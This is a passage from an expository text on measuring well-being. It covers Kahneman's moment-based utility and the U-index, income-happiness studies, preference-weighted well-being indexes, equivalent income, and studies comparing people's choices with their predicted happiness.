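Ruth rated her life at 7 out of 10 both before and after she changed jobs, but she now feels worse on most days. In his work from 1997 to the mid-2000s, Daniel Kahneman argued for giving more weight to daily feelings than to ratings like Ruth's. People live one moment at a time, so on this view Ruth's happiness over a month depends on how she felt from moment to moment, not on how she judges it when an interviewer asks her to look back. The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan defends a similar view, though he counts feelings of purpose as well as pleasure.

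Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he has no preference between them. Neither his choices nor his opinion of his breakfasts would show that one toaster hurts him.

### Adding up moments

Suppose Ruth rates her feelings from −5 to +5, where 0 is neither good nor bad. Two hours with friends at +3 add 6 to her total, and an hour in traffic at −2 takes away 2, which leaves 4 for the three hours. Feelings change continuously, so the general formula is an integral:

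total = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how good or bad she feels at time t, and the integral adds this up over the whole period.

Kahneman and colleagues prove that the formula follows from three conditions. First, adding a stretch of neutral time to an experience leaves its total unchanged. Second, making any moment feel better never lowers the total. Third, raising a feeling by one point for an hour counts the same anywhere on the scale, so going from −3 to −2 counts as much as going from 2 to 3. The third condition is the most demanding because it requires the steps on the scale to be equal. Kahneman and colleagues also give a version for scales that only rank feelings, but using it requires working out how to convert the ratings into amounts before adding them.

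The formula also needs a fixed zero point, because experiences differ in length. If a three-hour dinner feels like +1 throughout and a one-hour concert feels like +2, the dinner totals 3 and the concert 2. But if the feeling Ruth scores as +1 is actually neutral, every score is a point too high, and the correct totals are 0 for the dinner and 1 for the concert. Kahneman and colleagues think that people can identify the neutral point reliably, and compare it to feeling neither hot nor cold. If someone puts each hand in a different pail of warm water, both hands will eventually have this same neutral feeling, even though the water temperatures differ.

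A total of moment-to-moment feelings counts every moment equally, whenever it happens. Part of the appeal is that this rules out giving less weight to next year's pain than to today's pleasure. It also means that the order of events makes no difference. A career that starts miserably and ends happily has the same total as one that goes the other way, although many people would much rather have the first. Defenders can reply that the first career seems better because hope and pride make its moments feel better, in which case the total already includes the difference. That reply doesn't answer someone who thinks improvement matters even when the feelings add up to the same amount.

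Kahneman and colleagues meant the formula for cases where someone has already decided that an experience should be judged by how it feels, as is plausible for a painful medical procedure. They did not claim that the total is all that matters in a life.

### What memory leaves out

People's ratings of an experience afterwards barely reflect how long it lasted, though they are much easier to collect than moment-to-moment reports. In a study at a Toronto hospital, patients having a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the whole procedure. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but the correlation between length and overall rating was 0.03. The average of patients' discomfort at the worst moment and in the final moments predicted the ratings far better, with a correlation of 0.67.

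If endings matter this much, adding some milder pain at the end of an experience should improve the memory of it. Researchers tested this on 682 colonoscopy patients. For a randomly chosen half, they left the instrument in place for about an extra minute, which was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before. The patients who had the extra minute remembered the procedure as less bad.

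The same thing can happen with choices. In another experiment, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more. But when asked which they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants picked the longer one, apparently because they disliked the memory of it less.

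These experiences were short, and people could only endure them. Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. Memories also affect people later. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy as bearable may be more willing to have the next one, and someone who goes on safari may enjoy telling friends about it for years. The sum-of-moments account can include these benefits, but only by counting how the later moments feel.

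### The U-index

Adding up feelings across people is also difficult because one person's 4 may be another's 6. In *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, Kahneman and Krueger (2006) propose a cruder measure that avoids this problem. The U-index (for "unpleasant" or "undesirable") is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. An episode is unpleasant if its highest-rated feeling is negative.

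Ruth might describe one working day like this, rating each feeling from 0 to 6:

| Episode | Hours | Strongest pleasant feeling | Strongest unpleasant feeling | Unpleasant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Drive to work | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Desk work | 6 | 4 | 3 | No |
| Lunch | 1 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Late meeting | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Drive home | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Evening | 4.5 | 5 | 2 | No |

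The drive home is a tie, and ties do not count as unpleasant. Ruth spent 2.5 of her 16 waking hours in an unpleasant state, so her U-index for the day is 2.5 ÷ 16, or about 16%.

This calculation assumes that Ruth uses the scale in the same way for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. It does not assume that the steps on the scale are equal, or that she uses the numbers as other people do. If she were more reserved and never rated any feeling above 3, the index would be the same as long as she ranked her feelings in the same order.

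However, the index ignores intensity. Two hours of mild irritation count as much as two hours of despair, as long as each is stronger than the pleasant feelings that go with it. The result also depends on which feelings the researchers ask about. Adding another negative feeling to the list can raise the index but never lower it, and Kahneman and Krueger admit that there is no agreed way to choose the list. When critics pointed out the index's limits, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009) replied in *Rejoinder* that they had not meant it to cover every aspect of well-being.

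The 909 working women in the Texas diary study spent 17.7% of their time in an unpleasant state on average. The figure was 29% for the morning commute, 21% for work and 7% for socialising after work. A tenth of the women accounted for 38% of all the unpleasant time. Kahneman and Krueger take these findings as reasons to treat the mental health of this small group and to reduce the time people spend on activities such as commuting alone.

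The Texas figures also suggest why this approach counts against Ruth's new job. If she is like the average woman in the study, and her ten extra hours of work a week replace ten hours of socialising, she will spend almost an hour and a half more each week in an unpleasant state. This is a rough guess because ten more hours with friends might not be as pleasant as the first few.

### Income and how people feel

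Ruth's higher pay might make up for those hours by improving the rest of her week. For years, the best-known finding on this subject was that money stops improving people's feelings at about $75,000 a year. It comes from *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010), which analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents from 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes or no to questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry.

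Ladder scores rose steadily with the logarithm of household income, even well above $120,000. Feelings also improved with income, but people with more than $120,000 felt no better than those with $90,000 to $120,000. This implied that the improvement had stopped somewhere in the band below, $60,000 to $90,000. The famous $75,000 is the middle of that band. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that a high income buys life satisfaction but not happiness.

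Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such limit. He used experience sampling to collect about 1.7 million answers from 33,391 employed American adults to the question "How do you feel right now?", on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Feelings improved with the logarithm of income at almost exactly the same rate above $80,000 as below it. The participants were not a representative sample, but biased recruitment seems unlikely to have produced such a linear relationship.

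Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they had disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) accept that average happiness keeps rising with income and blame the earlier result on the yes-or-no questions. At high incomes, respondents were already giving 89% of the possible happy answers, so the questions could barely detect a contented person becoming happier. Similarly, a test for dementia cannot show who is cleverest, because most healthy people pass it easily.

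That left the possibility that money stops helping the unhappy. To check, Killingsworth and colleagues ranked the people in each income band by happiness and compared those at the same rank, such as 15% from the bottom. At that rank, happiness rose quickly with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among the happiest 30%, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They suggest that money can relieve some kinds of misery but not others, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

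This second finding is less secure than the first. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the reanalysis took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the new data. When he let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fitted the unhappy group about as well as a bent one, at least up to $200,000, above which there were few observations. So average feelings keep improving as income rises above $75,000, but it is unclear whether the least happy people are an exception.

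Even so, income matters less for feelings than for satisfaction. In Killingsworth's data, income had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction and 0.09 with momentary feelings. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 felt only about five points better, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. On that trend, a rise in income from $60,000 to $85,000 goes with an improvement of about 0.6 points, and some of this may not be due to the money. Killingsworth also found that people's sense of control over their lives accounted for 74% of the link between income and feelings. If Ruth's new job pays more but leaves her with less control over her time, she may gain less than 0.6 points.

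Some of the gap between feelings and satisfaction may come from poor measures of feelings. Earlier studies that compared countries using Gallup's yes-or-no questions found that national income was closely linked to life satisfaction but only weakly to feelings. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) used surveys from 33 European countries that gave people four possible answers when asking how often in the past week they had felt happy, enjoyed life, or felt sad or depressed. Doubling national income per person went with an extra 0.93 points of satisfaction and 0.61 points of emotional well-being, both on scales from 0 to 10. However, people were recalling a whole week, so their general opinion of their lives may have influenced their answers.

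### Children, degrees and time pressure

Ladder scores also show little of how parents' feelings differ from other people's. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, people with children at home gave their lives slightly lower ladder scores than otherwise similar people, but the difference was only about a ninth of that between people with high and low incomes. For stress, the difference associated with children was about two and a half times the one associated with income. Parents were also more worried and sad, but they reported about as much happiness and enjoyment as everyone else.

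Kahneman and Krueger found something similar when they compared diaries with general questions about how much people enjoy various activities. People rate childcare highly in answer to general questions, but in the Texas diaries they rated it about as enjoyable as housework and less enjoyable than watching television. Kahneman and Krueger suggest that parents answering a general question think of how much they value having children, and that some may be embarrassed to say they don't enjoy looking after them. The diary is therefore the better guide to how an afternoon of childcare feels, though it doesn't show that parents are wrong to value the afternoon for other reasons.

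College graduates report clearly higher ladder scores and more stress than people without a degree, but almost the same levels of happiness and sadness. Among the women in Texas, constant pressure to work fast was more closely linked to bad feelings at work than to low job satisfaction, while a low-status job was more closely linked to low satisfaction. Ruth's new job may well combine higher status with more time pressure, which would help explain why her satisfaction held up while her days got worse.

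### Feelings or satisfaction as the target

The main argument against aiming at life satisfaction is that respondents choose the standard they use to judge their lives, and can change it. Ruth may now compare herself with colleagues who earn $150,000. If her standards rose along with her pay, she could keep answering 7 however much her life improved. This might explain why satisfaction in China did not rise between 1994 and 2005, although average real income grew two and a half times.

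If shifting standards hide real improvements, better circumstances should be linked more strongly to feelings than to satisfaction. Kahneman and Krueger found the opposite for income and marriage, which were more closely related to life satisfaction than to feelings. Kidney patients on dialysis were in about as good a mood through the day as a matched group of other people, although one might expect the patients to have low standards and bad days. Shifting standards are still a problem in principle, but people's feelings seem to adapt at least as much as their judgements do.

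Adaptation is also awkward for those who would make feelings the goal. If dialysis patients feel as good as other people from moment to moment, a government that looked only at feelings would see little benefit in curing them, apart from the added years of life. Most patients would presumably disagree. A defender of this approach could reply that patients overestimate how much a cure would improve their days, and some may. But they may also want to travel, or to stop depending on a machine, whether or not it would improve their mood.

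Purpose and achievement raise a similar problem. Someone who spends five years writing a difficult book may have many bad afternoons and never regret it. Dolan's version of the view answers part of this objection by counting her sense of purpose while she writes, but it counts the quality of the book only through how she feels about it. People also say they want more than good feelings. When Daniel Benjamin and his collaborators asked people to choose between small improvements in 136 aspects of life, feeling happy did not rank especially high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*.

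How much these objections matter depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two ways of performing a painful procedure has little reason to care about anything except pain, safety and whether patients will come back. A choice of career also affects what a person achieves, and the sum of Ruth's moment-to-moment feelings measures only one of the several things she cares about.

### Kahneman's change of mind

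Kahneman himself came to doubt that people are after good moments. In a November 2018 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), he explained why he had left happiness research. UCLA Anderson Review quotes him as saying that people "actually want to maximize their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives." He said much the same to the newspaper Haaretz, in an interview that Conversable Economist (2019) quotes: "I gradually became convinced that people don't want to be happy."

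How people spend their time helped persuade him. His research had found that seeing friends is among the most reliable ways to feel good. But Quartz's *A Nobel Prize-winning psychologist says most people don't really want to be happy* describes how people pursuing long-term goals often give seeing friends low priority. Ruth did this when she took the job.

He had changed his mind about what people want, not about whether affect can be measured. Five years later, he and his co-authors on the income study still called experience sampling the gold standard for measuring emotional well-being. A hedonist could agree with him about what people want and conclude that they often want the wrong thing. For anyone who thinks people's own goals should determine what to aim for, his change of mind is a strong reason to stop aiming only at good moments. It is a weaker reason to aim only at life satisfaction,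 because people may have goals that a satisfaction score also leaves out.

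## The case for weighting aspects of well-being by people's own preferences

An interviewer could study how Ruth's new job has affected her by asking about many parts of her life instead of one overall score. Someone would then have to decide how much each answer counts. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, gives equal weight to longevity, education and standard of living, according to UCLA Anderson Review, although people may not care about the three equally. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that any weights that do not reflect people's own views of their lives can be criticized as paternalistic, which means putting someone else's judgement of what is good for a person in place of her own.

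In an essay for the World Economic Forum (2015), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and their co-authors propose an index of survey answers about many aspects of life, with weights based on people's own choices. Bernheim and colleagues similarly combine reports and choices, but they consider only feelings. Benjamin's group also asks about things outside a person's mind, such as her children's health.

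### From choices to an index

The first step is to list the things people might care about. For a study published in 2014, the researchers compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. They have since collected more than 2,000. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) estimates weights for 126 of these.

In the 2025 study, participants rated their level of each aspect over the past year from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). In each of the questions that followed, they chose between two small changes to those levels. Someone who had rated her sleep at 58 and her financial security at 71 might have to choose between raising her sleep to 62 and raising her financial security to 73, with everything else in her life staying the same. The changes ranged from 1 to 8 points, and in about half the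 questions both options were losses.

Choices like these reveal an aspect's relative marginal utility, which is how much one more point of it is worth to a person compared with one more point of something else. If four more points of sleep appeal to her exactly as much as two more points of financial security, then a point of financial security is worth twice as much to her as a point of sleep. In general, the researchers assume that she prefers a change in aspect j to a change in aspect k if

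M_j × Δw_j > M_k × Δw_k

Here M_j is the marginal utility of aspect j, and Δw_j is the number of points on offer. People do not always choose consistently, so the model also includes random error:

probability of choosing j = Φ[ln(M_j × Δw_j / (M_k × Δw_k)) / σ]

The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. σ is larger for people whose choices are more erratic. If the two changes are worth the same to her, the logarithm is 0 and she is equally likely to choose either. If one is worth twice as much as the other and σ is 1, she chooses it about 76% of the time. The researchers look for the marginal utilities that best fit all the choices.

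These marginal utilities are the weights in the index. When a person's life changes, researchers multiply the change in each aspect by its weight and add up the results:

change in index = M_1 × Δw_1 + M_2 × Δw_2 + … + M_n × Δw_n

Suppose for simplicity that Ruth cares about only three things, and that her choices have revealed the weights in this table.

| Aspect | Before | After | Change | Weight | Change × weight |
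|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial security | 60 | 68 | +8 | 3 | +24 |
| Physical health | 70 | 64 | −6 | 4 | −24 |
| Time with friends | 65 | 57 | −8 | 1.5 | −12 |
| Total | | | | | −12 |

The index falls by 12, so by this measure the job made her worse off. Her life satisfaction could still have gone up, perhaps because she now compares herself with people she has overtaken. On the longer scale it might have risen from 70 to 73, though on a 10-point scale she would have answered 7 both times. The change in the index depends on her preferences. If she cared more about money and gave financial security a weight of 5, the same changes would raise the index by 4.

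The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, because people usually care less about each extra point of something as they get more of it. If that is true of Ruth, the original weights exaggerate her gains and understate her losses. So if the index falls, she is worse off, even if the changes are large. A small rise is less conclusive, because it might disappear if the researchers adjusted the weights as her life changed.

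### What people give most weight

The 2014 study by Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot used data from December 2011, when more than 4,600 Americans chose between options that differed in two to six aspects. Each of these aspects was "slightly", "somewhat" or "much" higher in one option than in the other. The overall well-being of the respondent and her family had the largest weight, followed by her family's happiness, her own health, and being a good person who lives by her values. In the main ranking of 108 aspects, life satisfaction came 11th, feeling happy 39th and the Cantril ladder 103rd.

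For the 2025 study, the researchers recruited 3,358 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The participants made more than a million choices in total. The main estimates come from the 896 people who answered questions about all 126 aspects. They made 574,282 choices, or about 640 each.

Family, financial security and health again had the largest weights, typically 5 to 20 times the weight of the average aspect. The weight for "your children's health", estimated only from parents, was 67 times the average. Happiness, life satisfaction and similar survey measures had only about 1.6 to 2 times the average weight, although people agreed about them more than about most other aspects. Status was near the bottom, along with global public goods and aspects such as feeling generous.

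The figure of 67 needs some caution. It implies that a one-point improvement in a child's health is worth more than 30 points of the parent's own life satisfaction. But no question offered more than eight points of one aspect against one point of another, so the researchers never saw anyone turn down such a trade. They used the model to infer the strength of the preference from how rarely people chose against it. Some parents may also have refused on principle to trade away even a small amount of a child's health.

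A point of health may also not be comparable to a point of status. Benjamin and colleagues compare this to asking whether people value grapes more than watermelons, which may depend on whether one counts pieces or pounds. To check, they recalculated the weights for a change of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings of an aspect vary, and found that the ranking barely changed.

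They also checked the weights against simpler questions. Respondents' ratings of how important each aspect was to them had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithms of the estimated weights. For ratings of how much they would give up to get more of each aspect, the correlation was 0.93. So people seem to give much the same answer whichever way researchers ask them. This supports the estimated weights, but all the questions were hypothetical, so it does not show that people would act on their answers.

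Weights varied greatly from person to person but much less between groups. Women gave more weight than men to not feeling anxious, older people gave more weight to physical health, and Black respondents gave more weight to not suffering discrimination. Richer and poorer people had similar weights throughout. The 2014 study also found broad agreement about personal choices, but less agreement when people imagined voting on national policies. The condition of animals, nature and the environment ranked first among liberals and 113th among conservatives.

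### Equivalent income

Marc Fleurbaey, Koen Decancq and Erik Schokkaert have a rival way of respecting people's preferences. They express how well off someone is as an amount of money, called her equivalent income. If she had that income and the best levels of everything else she cares about, she would consider her life exactly as good as the one she has now. The measure allows comparisons between people, whereas Benjamin's index mainly tracks how one person's life changes.

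Suppose that, apart from income, only working hours matter, and that the hours in Ruth's old job were ideal. If, as before, an extra $15,000 a year would just make up for her ten extra hours a week, her equivalent income in the new job is $85,000 − $15,000 = $70,000. It was $60,000 in her old job, so she has gained. Her colleague Dev has the same pay and hours, but he would need only an extra $5,000 to make up for the longer hours. His equivalent income is $80,000, so he is better off than Ruth, even if he is gloomy and rates his life at 5 out of 10.

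One reason to ignore Dev's low score is that going by people's satisfaction can conflict with their own judgements about their lives, as Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015) argue in *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*. Fleurbaey and colleagues had earlier traced this conflict to people's shifting standards. They imagine an average Icelander with a university degree, an income of $36,510 and a life expectancy of 81.5 years, and an average person in Sierra Leone with no schooling, an income of $806 and a life expectancy of 41.8 years. If both had grown used to their circumstances, they might report the same satisfaction. Yet both would probably prefer the Icelander's life, so treating them as equally well off would go against their preferences.

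The example is hypothetical, and people in richer countries actually tend to report higher satisfaction. But it shows a possible error that surveying more people would not remove.

Researchers need to know what people would give up for better health or shorter hours, and they often estimate this from satisfaction surveys. *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, a comparison of income and equivalent income in the European Union between 2007 and 2011, takes this approach. With b and c again standing for the effects of ln(income) and of a condition such as chronic pain on satisfaction,

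equivalent income = income × exp(c/b)

If b is 0.5 and c is −0.5, a person with chronic pain and an income of $60,000 has an equivalent income of about $22,000. If b is only 0.25, their equivalent income is about $8,100. The small income coefficients that made other estimates hard to believe are therefore a problem here too.

Someone can use satisfaction scores in this way and still reject them as a measure of welfare. If low expectations raise everyone's score by the same amount, the scores are misleading, but the ratio of c to b is still correct. However, if people get used to extra income faster than they get used to pain, b will be too small compared with c, and the calculation will exaggerate how much people would pay to be free of pain.

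Researchers also have to decide which levels of the other aspects to use as the reference. Fleurbaey (2016), in *Equivalent income*, acknowledges that this choice is partly a value judgement. If we used the long hours as the reference, Ruth and Dev would both have an equivalent income of $85,000 and so count as equally well off. Researchers usually choose the best level, which has some appeal because it seems odd to adjust the income of someone who already has ideal hours. But Ruth's and Dev's preferences are the same whichever reference we choose, so we can't use those preferences to decide which one is right.

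### Counting the same thing twice

Many aspects on Benjamin's list overlap. "Your financial security" and "you not worrying about money" seem to be partly the same thing, and life satisfaction may partly reflect all the other aspects. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this overlap does not distort the weight of any single aspect, provided that respondents imagine only that aspect changing. It becomes a problem when researchers add up the aspects. If they included life satisfaction as a fourth row in Ruth's table, they might count part of the benefit of her extra money twice.

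The 2014 study outlines a test for overlap between aspects. Suppose a point of financial security is worth 3 and a point of not worrying about money is worth 2. If the aspects are separate, one point of each together should be worth about 5. If people's choices show that the two are worth only 3.5 together, then 1.5 of the value is overlap, and the index should not include both in full. The test is sensible, but 126 aspects make 7,875 possible pairs, so researchers would have to use their own judgement to choose which to test.

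Double counting also arises between people, and careful wording would not prevent it. The ten aspects with the largest weights in the 2025 study all involve the respondent's family or others close to her. If a girl recovers from asthma, her index and both her parents' indexes go up, and a government that added the three together would count her recovery three times. Some of this extra counting is legitimate, since the parents will sleep better and worry less. But they also want her to be well for her own sake, and satisfying that wish does not obviously benefit them, just as a hungry person does not obviously benefit from giving away her sandwich. An index of people's own welfare would have to separate these two reasons for caring about a child's health, and respondents' choices in the survey do not distinguish them.

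### Choices that cost nothing

Respondents had nothing at stake, so they could give answers that made them look good. The low ranking of status is suspicious, because people often seem to care a great deal about status in everyday life. In the 2014 study, social status and power over other people even had negative weights, as if respondents would rather have less of them.

In 2024 and 2025, the researchers asked respondents whether someone might play down how much they wanted each aspect to avoid looking bad. The answers explained 15% of the variation in the weights. Removing their influence left the ranking largely intact, but lowered the weight of a partner's health and raised that of having a higher income than other people. In a revised summary of the study, Benjamin and colleagues are more cautious about what comes first. They give a range of estimates, some of which probably correct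 too much for this bias, and conclude that people most value family, money and health, "not necessarily in this order".

People may also find the questions hard to answer, even if they are honest. The researchers cite an experiment in which people's answers to hypothetical questions overstated what they would pay for a beef steak, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. This is encouraging because the index depends only on comparisons. But people have bought steaks before, whereas few have ever had to imagine their sense of purpose rising from 58 to 62.

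The 2014 study offers a more ambitious defence, which is that respondents who give status no weight may be describing the preferences they would like to have, and that these may be a better guide to their welfare than the preferences they act on. This may be true, but it weakens the claim that the index rests on what people would choose. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Benjamin would like governments to hold off on using any of the new well-being measures, including this one, until basic research has made them more accurate.

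### Whose weights?

A government could hardly ask every citizen to make 640 choices, so it would use average weights. But if Ruth cares much more about her friends than most people do, an index with average weights could count a change she regrets as a gain for her. Calculating separate averages for men and women, or for young and old, would not help much because most of the variation in weights is within such groups.

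People's preferences also depend on their circumstances. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,005 people in the UK and 2,003 in the US. Respondents chose between two equally long lives. In one they felt happy but had poor physical health, and in the other they had excellent physical health but did not feel happy. Other versions of the question replaced feeling happy with being satisfied with life or finding it worthwhile.

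Across the three versions, 50.4% of British and 53.7% of American respondents chose poor health with high subjective well-being. But people who were themselves in poor physical health were about 34 percentage points more likely to choose this option than otherwise similar people in excellent health. Happier people were also more likely to choose it, though the effect was smaller. People aged 60 or over were about 24 points less likely to choose it than people under 30.

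Healthy people may not realise how well others adapt to illness, so the researchers told a random half of the respondents that many people with chronic illness or disability live fulfilling lives. This made Americans about 7 points more likely to choose the happier life for themselves, but had no clear effect in the UK. So a lack of information explains only a small part of the difference between healthy and ill people. Respondents' own happiness also had little influence on what they chose for a friend. Their own physical health mattered less for choices for a friend in the UK, and made no clear difference to them in the US.

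These findings seem to contradict the 2025 study, where people with lower levels of many aspects of health gave more weight to improving them. This may be because the studies asked different questions. Benjamin's group asked about small improvements to people's current lives, while Adler and colleagues asked people to choose between two very different lives. Someone with a bad back may very much want it to hurt a little less and still think she could be happy with it. The cause of the pattern is also unclear. Illness might teach people that happiness matters more, or people who never cared much about their health might be more likely to lose it.

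A health service would get different weights from its patients than from the general public. Patients know more about being ill, but the public includes people who have recovered and most of the taxpayers who fund treatment. A treatment might also change a patient's own weights. Suppose an operation restores a man's health but leaves him less happy, perhaps because he has lost touch with the friends he made in hospital. The operation may have made him worse off by the weights he had as a patient but better off by the weights he has now. Researchers could calculate the index with both sets of weights and would have a clear answer if the results agreed. If the results disagreed, respecting his preferences would not tell the researchers which set to use.

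## Do people choose what they expect to make them happiest?

If people chose whatever they expected to make them happiest, nobody would need to weight a hundred aspects of life. Choices and happiness measures would conflict only when people misjudged what would make them happy. Many economists who use happiness data assume something like this. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, they treat survey answers as showing what people would choose if they knew how their choices would turn out.

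Ruth's job shows why the assumption is hard to test. She has felt worse since taking it, but we cannot tell from how she feels now whether she wrongly expected to feel better or expected to feel worse and took the job anyway.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about predicted well-being, the well-being a person expects from an option when choosing. Ruth's prediction and her choice would rest on the same beliefs, so if she wrongly thought she would get used to the long days, the mistake would affect both. If she expected to be happier in her old job and still took the new one, a wrong forecast cannot explain her choice.

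### Thirteen hypothetical choices

For a 2012 study, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative US telephone survey, and 633 Cornell University students. They wrote 13 scenarios, each with two options, such as an $80,000 job and a $140,000 job that leaves less time for sleep. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

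The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. On the choice between sleep and pay, they agreed for 92% of the telephone respondents, 87% of the Denver patients and about three-quarters of the students. Almost all the disagreements were in the same direction. Among the students, 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the reverse.

The table shows the students' answers to six of the scenarios, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

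| First option | Second option | Same answer to both questions | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family | Saving the $500 fare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Concert | Friend's birthday dinner | 78% | 15% | 7% |
| More sleep | Higher pay | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Livelier college | More selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
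| Interesting internship | Boring internship that helps later | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The fruit scenario was a check on the method. An apple and an orange differ mainly in how much a person will enjoy them, so the option people would choose should match the one they expect to make them happier, and it did. The college and internship scenarios came from a separate survey that asked students about the most important decisions they had made. Agreement was lower for these, which suggests that people are less likely to go by expected happiness when more is at stake.

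Agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95% across scenarios and versions of the questionnaire. The 83% average therefore depends on which situations the researchers happened to write, and it is weak evidence of how often people in ordinary life choose what they expect to make them happiest. A later study that used the same method with low-income South Africans found agreement of 84% to 90%.

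Whether people choose the option they expect to make them happier also depends on how much the other option offers. Some Denver respondents imagined being a painter who could either earn $40,000 and become famous after death or earn more and be forgotten. They answered for three different salaries in the second career. Among those whose answers moved consistently with the salary, 22% gave conflicting answers about choice and happiness for at least one salary, compared with an average of 12% for any single salary. If the survey had tested more salaries, it would probably have found more people willing to give up some happiness for something else.

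In all seven scenarios that offered more money, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting which option would make them happier, although in one scenario the difference was clear only among the students. In Benjamin and colleagues' last scenario, respondents could take a 20% pay cut to work in a city where many of their friends lived, or a 10% rise to work where they knew nobody. Of the Denver patients, 14% expected to be happier near their friends but chose the rise, and 2% did the opposite.

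The students' own happiness predicted their choices much better than any of the eleven other aspects of life they rated. With the other aspects held constant, a one-point difference on the seven-point happiness scale went with a 0.46-point difference on the six-point choice scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. The effects of these other aspects were small on average but not in every scenario. In the internship scenario, happiness alone explained 24% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37%.

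### Could the disagreements be noise?

Asking people both questions might create some of the gap, because they may assume the researchers want two different answers. To check this, Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents only one of the questions. The share of people favouring an option then differed between the two questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both. So asking both questions may account for about a third of the gap.

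Random error in the happiness ratings could also make other aspects look more important than they are. If a student's rating misses some of the happiness she expects from a job, her rating for sense of purpose may pick up what is missing. The researchers surveyed 230 students twice, used the differences between their answers to estimate the error, and corrected for it. This raised the figure for happiness from 0.46 to 0.59. The figures for purpose, control, family happiness and status also rose slightly, whereas they would have fallen towards zero if they had reflected only error.

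The researchers also asked the students about any conflicting answers they might have given. Only 7% said that these were mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret such a choice. Weak willpower could also explain the conflicts, so the researchers asked many respondents which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of cases, this differed from the option they thought they would choose. The other aspects still helped to explain people's choices when the researchers excluded these cases.

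### Medical students' real choices

All these choices were hypothetical. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014), the same four economists analyse real choices made by medical students, who ranked hospital training programmes. These programmes, called residencies, last three to seven years and affect where a doctor lives and what career she has. A central system matches students to programmes and is designed so that students have almost nothing to gain by misstating their preferences.

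The 561 students, from 23 medical schools, answered the survey in the days after the deadline for rankings, before anyone knew the results. They had thought about the decision for months, and their beliefs had had little time to change since then. They rated each of their top four programmes from 1 to 100 on nine features. They used the same scale to rate how happy they would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where they would be on the Cantril ladder.

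The researchers then estimated how strongly each feature predicted the students' rankings and each kind of well-being. The table gives the results for six of the features.

| Feature | Choice | Life satisfaction | Ladder | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Location | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Life seeming worthwhile | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
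| Career prospects | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Appeal to partner | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The other three features were stress, anxiety and control over one's life. Stress and anxiety clearly lowered the happiness students expected but had almost no effect on how they ranked the programmes.

Suppose two programmes are the same except that one scores 20 points higher for prestige. The figure of 2.5 implies that a student has a 62% chance of ranking the more prestigious one higher. The 0.0 in the last column implies that she is equally likely to expect to be happier at either programme.

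The ratio of two figures in a column gives a marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. For prestige and social life, the ratios are:

choice: 2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.6

life satisfaction: 0.7 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.26

ladder: 0.9 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.28

happiness: 0.0 ÷ 3.3 = 0

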